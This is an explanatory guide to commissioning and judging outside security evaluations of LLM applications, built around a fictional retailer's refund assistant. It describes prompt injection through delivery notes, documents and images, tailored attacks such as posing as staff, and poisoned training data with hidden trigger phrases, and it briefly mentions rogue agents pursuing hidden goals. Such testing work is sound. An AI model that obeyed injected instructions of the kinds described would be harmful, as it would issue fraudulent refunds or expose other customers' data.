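# Third-party security evaluation of LLM applications: what it covers and how its independence is judged

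## What is a third-party security evaluation of an LLM application?

In a third-party security evaluation of an LLM application, an outside organisation examines a product built around a large language model (LLM), usually by attacking it with the owner's permission, and reports what it finds. An LLM is a program trained on large amounts of text to predict how a passage will continue. An LLM application combines the model with instructions, data sources, tools, filters and an interface. It may be a customer-service chatbot, a search assistant for company documents, or an agent, which is an application that can take actions such as sending email. Companies commission these evaluations to find weaknesses before attackers do and to have evidence to show customers, insurers and regulators.

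These evaluations grew out of conventional security testing, and the same firms often do both. The risk consultancy Kroll, in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026), reports more than 100 assessments of products with generative AI components in 2025. The evaluations test the whole product, not just the model. The *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from the Singapore non-profit AI Verify Foundation, explains that connecting a model to existing data, processes and systems adds points at which the product can fail, and that how much failure is tolerable depends on the use.

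### How an application is put together

Suppose a retailer runs a support assistant on its website. When a customer types a question, the assistant checks the help documents and the customer's record, then replies. If a refund seems due, it issues amounts up to $100 on its own and refers larger ones to staff.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) describes the usual components of such a product in its *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026): a model, a system prompt, an external source of knowledge, and filters. The refund assistant has these and, because it acts as well as talks, some others:

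- The model, which the retailer rents from a large developer and cannot inspect from the inside.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that precedes every conversation. It tells the model to keep to the shop's business and to refund only goods that are faulty or that the customer has sent back.
- A search component, which finds relevant passages in the help documents and puts them in the model's input before it answers. This design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).
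- Two tools. One fetches the customer's record, including a free-text delivery note that customers write themselves. The other pays refunds. Ordinary program code in the refund tool rejects any sum above $100, but the model judges whether a refund is deserved.
- An input filter, which screens messages before they reach the model, and an output filter, which screens replies and proposed tool calls.
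- Logs of conversations, retrieved passages and tool calls. Without them an evaluator sees only the reply on the screen, and the assistant may announce a refund that the tool never paid.

### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

Testing the $100 limit is easy. The tester requests $101 and checks that the code refuses, and code that refuses once will refuse again. The model's judgement about who deserves a refund is harder to test because LLM outputs are probabilistic, so the same message can lead to a refusal on one run and a refund on the next. IMDA therefore advises testers to repeat their runs and to distrust results that vary widely between them. The developer may also change the model after the test.

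Finding rare failures takes many test prompts. IMDA estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts for each category of risk. That looks much too low. If the attempts are independent, 10,000 prompts give only about a 63% chance of seeing at least one such failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. At that failure rate, a shop with 50,000 conversations a month would see about five failures in that time.

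Repetition helps with variable outputs, but it doesn't change the fact that instructions and data reach the model through one channel. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares this problem with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a field on a web page, and the database runs them. Programmers can reliably prevent this by passing the input to the database in a form that it never interprets as a command. An LLM has no equivalent protection. The system prompt, the customer's message and the help documents all arrive as one run of text, and the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word.

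Text from any of these sources can therefore act as an instruction. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. It is called indirect when the text arrives through a document, web page or tool output. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application. A customer of the fictional retailer could hide a similar instruction in the delivery note.

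David C sees a good chance that nobody will fix prompt injection as thoroughly as programmers fixed SQL injection, and he advises designers to limit the damage instead. Since a successful injection is close to expected, an evaluator's more useful finding is what the injection lets an attacker do. David C puts the worst case at whatever an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. For the refund assistant, that means opening every customer record the first tool can access and issuing as many $100 refunds as the second tool allows.

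Something very like this happened in a real test, when Kroll's testers laid text over the image of an invoice and got a retailer's refund application to immediately approve a claim that should have gone to manual review. Kroll reports on its *AI Security Testing Services* page that 92% of its assessments found a prompt injection vulnerability, and that 80% of those vulnerabilities were of medium or high risk. Kroll sells the tests, and its clients are not a random sample of companies, so the 92% is a poor estimate for LLM applications in general, though it is consistent with David C's argument.

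### Five services with similar names

A retailer that asks the market to "red team" its assistant may receive offers for quite different work.

| Service | What happens to the refund assistant | What the retailer receives |
|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Testers attack the conventional software: the website, logins, interfaces between programs and, if in scope, cloud storage | Vulnerabilities ranked by severity, with advice on fixes and often a retest |
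| Adversarial testing (red teaming) | People try to trick the assistant into undeserved refunds, other customers' data or forbidden replies | The attacks that worked, the harm each could do, and recommendations |
| Automated scanning | Software sends many attack prompts and scores the replies | Scores, chiefly the attack success rate (the share of attacks judged to have succeeded), which the retailer can recompute after each release |
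| Governance review | Reviewers read policies and records and ask who approved the $100 limit and who reads the logs | Gaps in controls and responsibilities, measured against a law, standard or internal policy |
| Certification | An outside body checks the product or the organisation against a named standard | A certificate with a stated scope, or a refusal |

Kroll's *Penetration testing* divides a conventional test into six stages: scoping, reconnaissance, scanning, threat modelling (working out who might attack and how), attack and reporting. Adversarial testing can follow much the same stages, but with a different goal. According to *AI Red Teaming*, a page from OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, conventional red teams test whether an attacker can get into a system, while AI red teams test whether an attacker can make a system act against its own constraints. For example,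 a customer might talk the assistant into an undeserved refund without breaking into the system, and a traditional penetration test could easily miss this.

"Red teaming" has two technical meanings. IMDA separates cybersecurity red teaming, which covers the whole technical stack, from content red teaming, which examines what the application produces. IMDA also uses the term for harmless exercises, such as simulating users who ask confusing questions.

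Scanning tools automate part of the attack. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (Purpura, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop that many of these systems share: one model writes an attack, the target replies, a second model judges the exchange, and the first model uses that verdict to revise the attack and try again. Each additional run costs little enough that vendors can charge by use. Microsoft (2025), for example, bills customers of its AI Red Teaming Agent for the automated evaluations used in a scan.

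Certification, unlike the other kinds of evaluation, ends in a formal statement. *Conformity assessment*, a page from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), defines it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. A penetration test report is not a certificate, even if it lists no flaws, because it covers only what testers found in the time they had. A certificate for a company's management of AI does not certify that any particular chatbot withstood attack.

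Suppliers do not keep to these distinctions, so an evaluation's written scope is a better guide to what it covers than its name. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, describes its LLM assessments as thorough testing "often called AI Red Teaming". GRC Solutions lists "AI governance validation", a check of oversight and accountability, among its red teaming services. KirkpatrickPrice's *AI Security Testing* offers a baseline penetration test, a continuous red team and an agent assessment as separate products, but its penetration test covers prompt injection and misuse of tools, which others would call red teaming.

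Third-party testing of an LLM application does not always cover security. In AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot, 16 specialist firms tested applications from 17 organisations. They tested 15 of the applications for inaccuracy and only three for security.

### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, gives the most exact definitions. An assessment is first-party when the product's provider performs it, and second-party when the assessor has a user's interest in the product, as a purchaser does. It is third-party when the assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest.

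An outside consultant's work counts as first-party if the consultant acts on behalf of the provider and under its control, and as second-party if the consultant acts for a purchaser in the same way. Kroll, for example, describes helping a retailer test a chatbot that another company was building for it. Under the ISO/IEC definitions that looks like a second-party assessment, though most people in the industry would call Kroll a third party.

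The industry uses the term more loosely. AI Verify Foundation required only that the tester be a different organisation from the one that had built or deployed the application. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) is stricter and defines third-party statements as those free of conflicts of interest, meaning ties or incentives that could bias the assessor. It covers developers of the most advanced models, not companies that only build on them, like the retailer. However, it argues that an audit of such a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the underlying model.

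The paper's terms are useful for applications too. Verification confirms whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation measures or characterises a system or organisation. For example, a third party could verify the claim that the refund tool never pays more than $100, and evaluate how often attackers obtain refunds they do not deserve. An audit is a systematic examination of evidence that may involve both verification and evaluation.

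An evaluation can involve up to five roles. The retailer is the evaluated company, and the outside firm is the evaluator. A relying party, such as a regulator or the insurer that sets the retailer's premium, acts on the report without having commissioned it. A standard-setter writes the requirements or methods. An accreditor formally recognises that the evaluator is competent and impartial.

ISO writes standards and leaves certification to others, but these roles are sometimes more closely linked. In Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* accredits firms that test AI systems. The foundation is a subsidiary of IMDA, which wrote the *Starter Kit*. Singapore has proposed an international standard for benchmarking and red teaming that builds on the *Starter Kit*, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.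 Sources also don't always use the ISO/IEC terms. *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026), from Singapore's Economic Development Board (EDB), uses "certify" in its headline where the ISO/IEC term would be "accredit".

### Who does the testing

Security consultancies sell their staff's time, crowdsourcing companies recruit freelance researchers for each job, and vendors of automated platforms sell software. OWASP's *AI Security Landscape*, a directory that does not aim to be complete, lists 238 commercial and 40 open-source products for AI security, with 39 entries under red teaming. Certification bodies issue certificates against standards. Non-profit and public evaluators seem to work more on the largest models than on retail chatbots. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives the British and American government institutes as examples. They tested models before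 release and found problems that the developers then fixed.

Service descriptions differ in what an evaluation includes. Kroll always tests the LLM as part of a penetration test of the surrounding web application. It also reviews the cloud configuration and gives the developers a questionnaire about parts of the system that a tester cannot reach. TrustedSec's *Large Language Model (LLM) Assessment* is mainly manual and concentrates on how the model interacts with the web application and its APIs. Its testers also try to corrupt training data and reconstruct sensitive data from the model's responses, and their report traces findings to root causes.

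HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)* bases its tests on the client's concerns. After about a week of scoping, a workshop turns these concerns into objectives, which researchers picked from a pool of more than a thousand then have 15 or 30 days to achieve. The client pays a bounty for each finding, and HackerOne recommends a minimum of $3,000 to $5,000 for critical findings and $200 to $500 for minor ones. The objectives can concern content as well as security. For example, HackerOne suggests $250 for a prompt that produces an image containing blood. It also recommends larger bounties for products that have already been thoroughly tested, which implies that researchers' effort depends on the reward. A short list of findings may therefore mean either that the product is robust or that the bounties were too low.

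The three firms could all test the refund assistant competently and still deliver reports with little overlap. Kroll's report would most likely cover badly configured cloud storage, and HackerOne's would most likely cover offensive replies if the retailer had made them an objective. Synack, another crowdsourcing company, divides the work differently. In its 2024 data sheet, it offers tests for eight of the ten risks on OWASP's Top 10 list for LLM applications and a separate content audit for bias and false statements.

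Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, a report on OWASP's criteria for choosing a vendor, notes that many buyers cannot tell whether a vendor can test how a real system behaves or only runs a packaged set of jailbreak prompts. These prompts are inputs that get a model to produce what its rules forbid. OWASP (2026) also lists several AI security specialists that larger security companies have bought, including SPLX, now part of Zscaler, and Lakera, now part of Check Point.

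## Which lists of risks set the scope?

Evaluators often define what they test by citing a risk taxonomy, which is a published list or classification of risks. Synack, for example, offers to test for eight of the ten risks on an OWASP list, and security teams use the same list as a coverage checklist for red teaming, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Four taxonomies are especially relevant to LLM applications: two lists from OWASP, the ATLAS knowledge base from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, and a profile from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). OWASP's entries are mostly weaknesses in the application, ATLAS catalogues what attackers do, and NIST's profile describes harms and their sources.

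### The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP first released this list in 2023 and published the current edition in August 2026. The current edition has the same ten categories as the 2025 edition, but eight have changed rank and one has a new name. For example, LLM05 was Improper Output Handling in 2025 and is now Data and Model Poisoning, so "LLM05" is ambiguous without a year. The ranks below come from *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, a company that sells scanners. The examples apply each entry to the refund assistant.

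| 2026 entry | 2025 rank | What it could mean for the refund assistant | Can prompting alone test it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | A delivery note contains an instruction to approve the refund | Yes, if testers can also plant text in notes and documents |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | The assistant gives one customer another customer's address | Mostly, though access rules show what else it could reveal |
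| 3. Excessive Agency | 6 | The tool that fetches customer records can also delete them | Partly; testers need the list of tools and permissions |
| 4. Supply Chain | 3 | A software library from another company contains malicious code | No; testers need an inventory of models, libraries and suppliers |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 4 | Someone has tampered with training data so that a certain phrase always earns a refund | No; testers need records of where the data came from and who could change it |
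| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 10 | An attacker sends floods of long requests, and the retailer pays for the computing | Partly; testers need the quotas and spending caps |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | The assistant invents a 90-day return period | Yes, with the real policy for comparison |
| 8. Hidden Context Exposure | 7 (as System Prompt Leakage) | A customer gets the assistant to repeat its refund rules | Yes, with the real text for comparison |
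| 9. Vector and Embedding Weaknesses | 8 | The search component retrieves a document meant only for staff | Partly; testers need to know who can read and add documents |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 5 | A reply contains code that a staff member's browser then runs | Partly; testers need to see what receives the reply |

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents what a passage is about. The search component uses embeddings to find passages related to a question. The training company SecureFlag describes hidden context as everything in the model's input that the user doesn't see, including the system prompt, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions.

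The order of the list mostly reflects expert opinion. Invicti reports that a practitioner vote carried three-quarters of the weight and that incident data, used for the first time, carried the rest. The data covered 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. That may be right, but the low count can't establish it, because vulnerability databases mainly record flaws in widely used products. A retailer that loses money to a doctored delivery note has little reason to file an entry.

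Misinformation shows the opposite gap. Voters ranked it near the bottom, although it was near the top in the incident record. Because the vote was weighted so heavily, it rose only from ninth to seventh. That rank offers little reassurance to a retailer whose main worry is invented return policies.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which publishes the list, credits hundreds of AI security experts. Its contributors and sponsors include companies that sell AI security products, such as Palo Alto Networks and WitnessAI.

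### The agentic list, ATLAS and NIST's profile

In December 2025 the same project published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers a model that is a component inside an application, while the agentic list covers a model that uses tools, keeps memory between sessions and affects other systems. The refund assistant has tools, so an evaluator needs both lists.

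The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications numbers its entries ASI01 to ASI10. In Agent Goal Hijack, an attacker replaces the agent's task with their own, for example through instructions in a delivery note read by a shop's AI assistant. In Tool Misuse, the assistant might issue twenty refunds in a row through a refund tool that is working as designed. Identity and Privilege Abuse could occur if the assistant opened records through an account that can see every customer's data. Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities concern tools and connectors from other companies. Unexpected Code Execution matters for agents that can run code, Memory and Context Poisoning chiefly for those that remember earlier conversations, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication for those that exchange messages with other agents. Cascading Failures are errors that spread, as when an order wrongly marked as returned also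 corrupts the shop's stock count. Human-Agent Trust Exploitation would occur if staff approved a $400 refund because the assistant's summary sounded confident. Rogue Agents covers agents that depart from their intended scope and may pursue hidden goals.

Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) wrote *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* with other volunteers. They cite a real incident or demonstrated attack for six of the ten entries, including EchoLeak, in which hidden prompts made AI office assistants leak data. Their review board included people from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, as well as the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents.

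MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) lists 16 tactics, which are an attacker's goals at different stages of an attack, such as Reconnaissance, Initial Access and Exfiltration. Each tactic has techniques, the methods for reaching that goal. One reconnaissance technique is to read a company's technical blogs to find out which AI systems it uses. Each technique has tags for the kind of system it applies to (predictive, generative or agentic AI, or the surrounding enterprise) and for its maturity, meaning how much evidence there is that it works. The lowest maturity level, Feasible, means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). An evaluator with only a week can use the tags to start with techniques for generative and agentic systems that attackers have already used.

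MITRE maintains ATLAS with help from industry. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, thank 16 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and JPMorganChase, for contributing to the latest phase of work, which added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, so evaluators who say they used it need to give the date of the version they used.

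The lists share contributors. Zenity helped MITRE turn Zenity's catalogue of attacks on agents into ATLAS techniques, and Zenity's technology chief sat on OWASP's agentic review board. Agreement between MITRE and OWASP on what threatens agents is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if they had worked separately.

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as AI 600-1, is broader and older, and defines twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse. NIST staff and guest researchers wrote it for voluntary use, with the help of a public working group. Five of the risks apply directly to the refund assistant: Information Security, Data Privacy, Confabulation (false statements made confidently), Human-AI Configuration (which includes over-reliance), and Value Chain and Component Integration. Harmful Bias or Homogenization also applies if the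 assistant turns down more refunds for customers who write in broken English, a problem with no entry of its own on OWASP's list. The other six are help with weapons of mass destruction, dangerous or hateful content, obscene content, information integrity, intellectual property, and environmental impacts. A retailer might test some of these to protect its reputation, but they have little to do with refund fraud.

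NIST labels some risks by their outcome (confabulation), some by what they can damage (privacy) and others by their source (the value chain).

Each taxonomy describes the same fraud differently. Suppose a customer hides an instruction in the delivery note and collects $100. On OWASP's LLM list, this is Prompt Injection, and the company loses money because of Excessive Agency. On the agentic list, it is Agent Goal Hijack followed by Tool Misuse. An analyst using ATLAS would record the steps, including studying the assistant (Reconnaissance), getting the note into its input (Initial Access) and collecting the money (Impact). Under NIST's profile, the fraud falls mainly under Information Security, which is too broad for a tester to use in choosing specific tests.

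### From a list to a scope

To turn a list into a scope, an evaluator checks each risk on the list against the product's design. For a read-only chatbot that answers from the model and its system prompt, without retrieving documents or using tools, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses don't apply, and Excessive Agency barely does. Prompt injection can come only from what users type or upload, and the likely damage is a bad reply or a leaked instruction. Supply Chain and Data and Model Poisoning still apply, because even the simplest chatbot depends on a trained model and the software that runs it.

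If the developer adds RAG, the tester needs permission to plant prompt injections in the documents and has to check whether the search component enforces access rights. If the chatbot also has tools, a wrong answer can lead to a wrong payment, so Excessive Agency becomes one of the main things to test and the agentic list also applies.

The evaluator also has to match the list's entries to the application's inputs. The refund assistant reads chat messages, delivery notes and help documents, so Prompt Injection requires at least three sets of tests. If customers can send photographs of damaged goods, it requires a fourth set, because the 2026 edition extends the entry to instructions hidden in images, audio and video.

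Some entries can't be assessed by prompting alone. If training data has been poisoned, a model may misbehave only when a particular phrase appears, and testers who don't guess the phrase will see normal behavior. The evaluator has to look at where the data came from, who could change it and whether anyone checked it. The retailer rents its model, so it may have little evidence to offer beyond the developer's statements. An honest evaluator would then record the entry as based on those statements, or as not assessed.

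The Supply Chain risk requires similar paperwork, namely an inventory of models, libraries and outside services with their versions and origins. Software composition analysis, which automatically checks a product's components against known flaws, can provide part of this inventory.

Excessive Agency is easier to misjudge because testing through prompts alone can seem sufficient. Suppose testers ask for a $150 refund 50 times and never get one. Either the model declined every time or the code in the refund tool blocked the payment, and only the code can be relied on to block a cleverer request. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* advises developers to enforce authorisation in downstream systems rather than leave it to the model. To check whether the retailer does this, testers need to read the tool logs or send the forbidden request straight to the tool. They also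 need to know what the tools can do. The same entry gives the example of a developer who wants an agent to read documents and installs an extension that can also change and delete them. Someone testing through the chat window might never learn that the delete function exists.

To test for Unbounded Consumption, a tester can measure what one expensive request costs, but flooding a live shop with such requests would cause the harm that the test is supposed to prevent. It is better to inspect the quotas and spending caps and run the flood on a copy of the system. Testers can easily try to trigger Hidden Context Exposure by prompting, but a leak is hard to confirm because a model asked for its instructions may generate plausible but false ones. The tester needs the real system prompt to check the output against.

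### What does "covers the OWASP Top 10" mean?

Buyers have sensible reasons to ask for a familiar list. The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a checkbox exercise. According to MITRE's *Weaknesses in OWASP Top Ten RC1 (2025)*, customers can use OWASP's older list for web applications to ask developers to meet minimum expectations. A retailer with no security staff can likewise ask an evaluator what it did about Excessive Agency. Common labels also let the retailer compare two firms' reports and see which entries one of them left out. The 2026 LLM list makes this easier with an appendix that maps its entries to specific versions of nine other frameworks, including ATLAS and NIST's profile.

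The labels make findings easier to compare, but they don't show how thoroughly each evaluator tested. Two evaluators can both report no findings under Prompt Injection when one sent five messages and the other spent a week testing delivery notes.

OWASP calls its web list primarily an awareness document and "the bare minimum" for penetration testing. Most forms of testing cannot cover insecure design, one of the entries, and to check whether logging works, an assessor has to hold interviews and sample past responses to incidents. OWASP therefore discourages claims of full coverage as "simply untrue", and recommends its Application Security Verification Standard, which it designed for testing, to companies that want a standard. This advice is about web applications, but the argument also applies to the LLM list, where poisoning and supply chain weaknesses are at least as hard to test from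 outside. Neither of OWASP's AI lists is a compliance framework, as CyberSaint's *What is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM and Agentic AI* points out, although companies can map both to ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems.

The breadth of the categories is another problem. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), written from a penetration tester's perspective, notes that half the categories on the web list now contain more than 30 catalogued types of weakness each. A firm could run one test per category and claim to cover all ten while leaving nearly all of those weaknesses untested. Firms still use the label partly because customers ask for it. In *OWASP Top 10*, a penetration tester who blogs as ryarmst describes telling prospective clients "yes, of course" when they ask for an OWASP Top 10 methodology, while thinking that the question makes no sense.

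A vendor's coverage of a list can be thin. In *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the scanner vendor Detectify compares its web scanner with the 2025 edition and claims some coverage of five of the ten entries. Coverage is "partial" for four of them, and for the fifth, Improper Output Handling, it is full only for output on web pages. For Prompt Injection, the scanner tests for template injection, a conventional flaw in which a web server runs a user's text as code. That test doesn't try to change a model's behavior, so the scanner could give the refund assistant a clean result without trying any prompt injections. The page also lists System Prompt Leakage as partly covered in the table but out of scope in the text below it, and never mentions Vector and Embedding Weaknesses.

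Detectify publishes the gaps and names other kinds of tool that a customer may need, including red teaming, which is more than many sellers would disclose. But a salesperson could truthfully shorten the table to "supports the OWASP LLM Top 10", and a buyer who saw only that phrase would learn almost nothing about which risks the product covers.

Even thorough tests of each entry can miss attacks that combine several. Straiker's *OWASP just released its first Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes a chain in which a hijacked goal leads to tool misuse, the failure spreads, and the people in charge miss it because they trust the agent's confident output. Straiker sells red teaming for agents, so it has a commercial interest in this claim, but the refund assistant could fail similarly. A customer could get it to reveal that refunds up to $100 need no human approval, then write a delivery note that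 asks for a $99 refund. A tester working entry by entry might rate the leaked rule as minor and never test an attack through the delivery note.

A useful coverage claim would be much narrower than "covers the OWASP Top 10". For example, an evaluator might state that for Prompt Injection in the 2026 edition, it planted 40 different instructions in delivery notes and help documents, ran each ten times with the refund tool switched on, and did not test images.

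## How is the adversarial test carried out?

Much of the work in an adversarial test comes before the first attack. The evaluator needs permission, a description of the system and a clear idea of who might attack it. The OWASP AI Exchange, OWASP's online guide to AI security, sets out a general approach in *AI security testing*: define the scope, understand the system, identify threats, design attacks, run them, assess the risks, plan the fixes and retest. For prompt injection it adds a more detailed procedure:

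1. Collect a base set of known attacks.
2. Tailor them to the application.
3. Pair each attack with a way of detecting success, and automate the runs as far as possible.
4. Plant attacks in any untrusted data that the application reads.
5. Add variations, such as synonyms or a different encoding.
6. Run the test several times on the production configuration.
7. Work out how much harm each successful attack did.
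8. Decide whether that harm is acceptable, given how likely the attack is.
9. Repeat the test regularly, and at least before deployment.

### Permission and scope

Testing the refund assistant requires permission from more than one company. The retailer can authorise attacks on its own website and tools, but the model runs on the developer's computers under the developer's terms of use. The *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025), published by Japan's AI Safety Institute, tells testers to comply with such terms. For example, if the licence limits the number of queries, testers should not flood the model with requests.

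The guide also recommends a contract that covers confidential information, the evaluator's own security, audits where necessary, and liability if the test breaks something. It suggests banning subcontracting too, though crowdsourced testing would need an exception.

The parties then decide where to run the test. Attacks on the live assistant could slow it down for real customers, and a system that learns from its conversations could get permanently worse. Testing a separate copy avoids both problems, but AISI Japan warns that the results may differ from those on the live system. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends testing with the same model version, prompts, tools, permissions and configuration as in production. For the refund assistant, a sensible compromise is a copy with the production configuration, fictional customers, and a payment service that records refunds without sending money.

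The application's filters should stay on during the test. The OWASP procedure sends attacks through the application's own interface, not straight to the model, so that the filters can block them. AISI Japan, however, suggests that testers may need to ask for some monitoring to be suspended, because a test can fill the logs with alarms. Muting an alarm doesn't affect whether an attack succeeds, but nobody learns how quickly staff would have reacted. Suspending a control that blocks suspicious accounts is worse, because the product being tested is then weaker than the one customers use.

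Before the attacks start, the testers and the retailer whose application they are testing agree on when to stop and whom to call. AISI Japan advises testers to report an urgent, critical vulnerability immediately instead of saving it for the report. The retailer also needs a way to tell the test from a real attack that happens in the same week.

### The system and its attackers

AISI Japan says testers should collect information including system and network diagrams, the system prompt, the filters, each plug-in's permissions, and the results of earlier tests. Testers use this to trace how information flows into and out of the model, because anyone who can write to one of its inputs is a potential attacker.

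The threat model states which of these attackers the test will imitate. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, it determines both which tests are fair game and what counts as harm. One threat model for the refund assistant might be:

> A customer with an ordinary account wants refunds for goods they have kept. They can chat with the assistant, edit their own delivery note and open more accounts, but they can't log in as staff or change the help documents.

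Under this threat model, an attack succeeds if it obtains a refund for unreturned goods, even if the conversation is polite. A rude reply doesn't count as a successful attack. Attacks by an employee who can edit the help documents would need a separate threat model, as would cases where an honest customer's confusing question triggers the wrong refund.

Threat models also leave some risks untested. To write the practical half of its guide, AISI Japan had a team attack a RAG chatbot that answered questions using a company's internal documents. The guide's annex lists seven risk scenarios, including leaked secrets, a poisoned document store and an overloaded system. The team put off testing one of them, in which employees use the chatbot to read documents they have no right to open. It rated the impact as high but the feasibility as low, because the environment it worked in did not manage access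 rights. That may be a good reason for putting off the test, but it doesn't apply to a company that does manage access rights.

### What each level of access reveals

An evaluator might get only a customer account or might also see the program code. The refund assistant has roughly four levels of access, and each normally includes the ones above it.

| Access | What the evaluator can find | What stays hidden |
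|---|---|---|
| Public interface: a customer account and the chat window | Attacks that an outsider could carry out today | Why an attack failed, and what the tools did in the background |
| Internal logs: retrieved passages, filter decisions, tool calls | Near misses, such as a $150 refund request that only the tool's limit stopped | Functions and permissions that no test happened to use |
| Configuration and code: system prompt, tool permissions, filter rules, the refund tool's program | Missing checks and excessive permissions; attacks designed around the actual rules | Behaviour that someone has trained into the model and that only a rare phrase triggers |
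| Model internals: token probabilities, activations (the model's intermediate calculations), weights | Some hidden behaviours and weaknesses that prompting misses | Nothing that the other levels show, but still no guarantee that every hidden behaviour comes to light |

The retailer can grant the first three levels but not the fourth, because it rents the model. AISI Japan therefore advises testers to decide the level of access separately for each component. Testers might be able to read the refund tool's code but test the model only from outside.

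The usual names for these levels are ambiguous. In AISI Japan's guide, white-box testing means that testers know the target's internal structure and design. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for full access to a model's activations and gradients, including the ability to retrain it. A firm that offers the retailer a "white-box test" almost certainly means one with access to the system prompt and the code, but it is worth checking with the firm.

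Black-box testing, in which testers know nothing about how the application works internally, is closest to an outside attacker's position. But an attacker can keep trying for as long as the assistant stays online, while the evaluator may have two weeks. Giving the evaluator the system prompt saves days of guessing at something a patient attacker would eventually work out. In Singapore's 2025 pilot, for example, the testing firm Advai attacked a fact-checking service that worked in several steps. AI Verify Foundation reports that Advai refined its attacks because it knew what each step passed to the next.

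Time matters for the same reason. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only the obvious vulnerabilities, because they don't have time to design new methods or rerun failed tests. Their claim is about tests for dangerous capabilities in the most advanced models, and testing a shop assistant should take less time. Even so, a week of black-box testing is weak evidence that an assistant is safe.

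Wider access creates risks for the retailer, since the logs contain customers' data and the code shows how to defeat its controls. Charnock and colleagues suggest safeguards that other industries already use, such as accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to what the evaluator needs, and a record of every file the evaluator opens.

### Choosing and tailoring the attacks

Testers usually start with a collection of known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool. The OWASP AI Exchange tells them to check that it covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, confusing the model about who is speaking, and disguising a request by encoding it. They leave out attacks whose success the client would accept, but save them in case the client later becomes less willing to accept the risk.

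Such collections reflect the concerns of the people who made them. In *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 practitioners who design and evaluate red teaming datasets. They found that these practitioners overlooked the context of use, the type of interaction and the particular users because of how they understood risk. They also note that most datasets rely on prompts in English. A collection built to elicit violent or hateful text may help the retailer avoid bad publicity, but it is unlikely to contain a forged record of a returned parcel.

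Tailoring fills this gap. The OWASP procedure tells testers to go after the data that this application could leak, the replies that would be unacceptable in this business, and the tools that this model can use. Its example of an unacceptable reply is a car dealer's chatbot that quotes a price. In the Singapore pilot, the testing firm AIDX wrote attacks around Malaysian religious, racial and cultural sensitivities for a customer service chatbot in Malaysia. For the refund assistant, tailored attacks might include:

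- a customer who claims in the chat to be a member of staff
- a long conversation that moves towards an undeserved refund in small steps
- a delivery note that imitates an internal record
- an instruction planted in a help document
- text in a photograph of supposedly damaged goods.

Attacks hidden in data should reach the model by the same route as real data. For example, a tester should save a malicious delivery note through the customer's account page, so that it passes through whatever checks the retailer applies there. Pasting the note into the chat doesn't test that route.

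Testers then vary the wording, encoding and formatting of failed attacks to see how easily the filters can be fooled. According to the OWASP AI Exchange, resistance to such variations reduces the risk only a little, because widely available tools can generate them. This resistance mostly stops people who are playing around, while someone who can earn $100 from each successful attack will keep trying.

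### What retrieval adds

Attackers can also target a RAG system through its documents, and the software that handles those documents can fail even if the model works perfectly. The OWASP AI Exchange divides this software into five layers.

| Layer | What happens there | A test for the refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | The system takes in documents | Submit a malformed file, or plant an instruction in a help page through the normal editing route |
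| Indexing | It splits documents into passages and stores them as embeddings | Delete a help page and check that its passages have also gone from the index and any cache |
| Retrieval | It picks passages that match a question | Search the index with a customer's permissions and look for passages meant only for staff |
| Prompt assembly | It inserts the passages into the model's input | Forge a passage's author or date and see whether the model trusts it more |
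| Output | It displays the reply or passes it on | Check whether code from a retrieved passage can run in the customer's browser |

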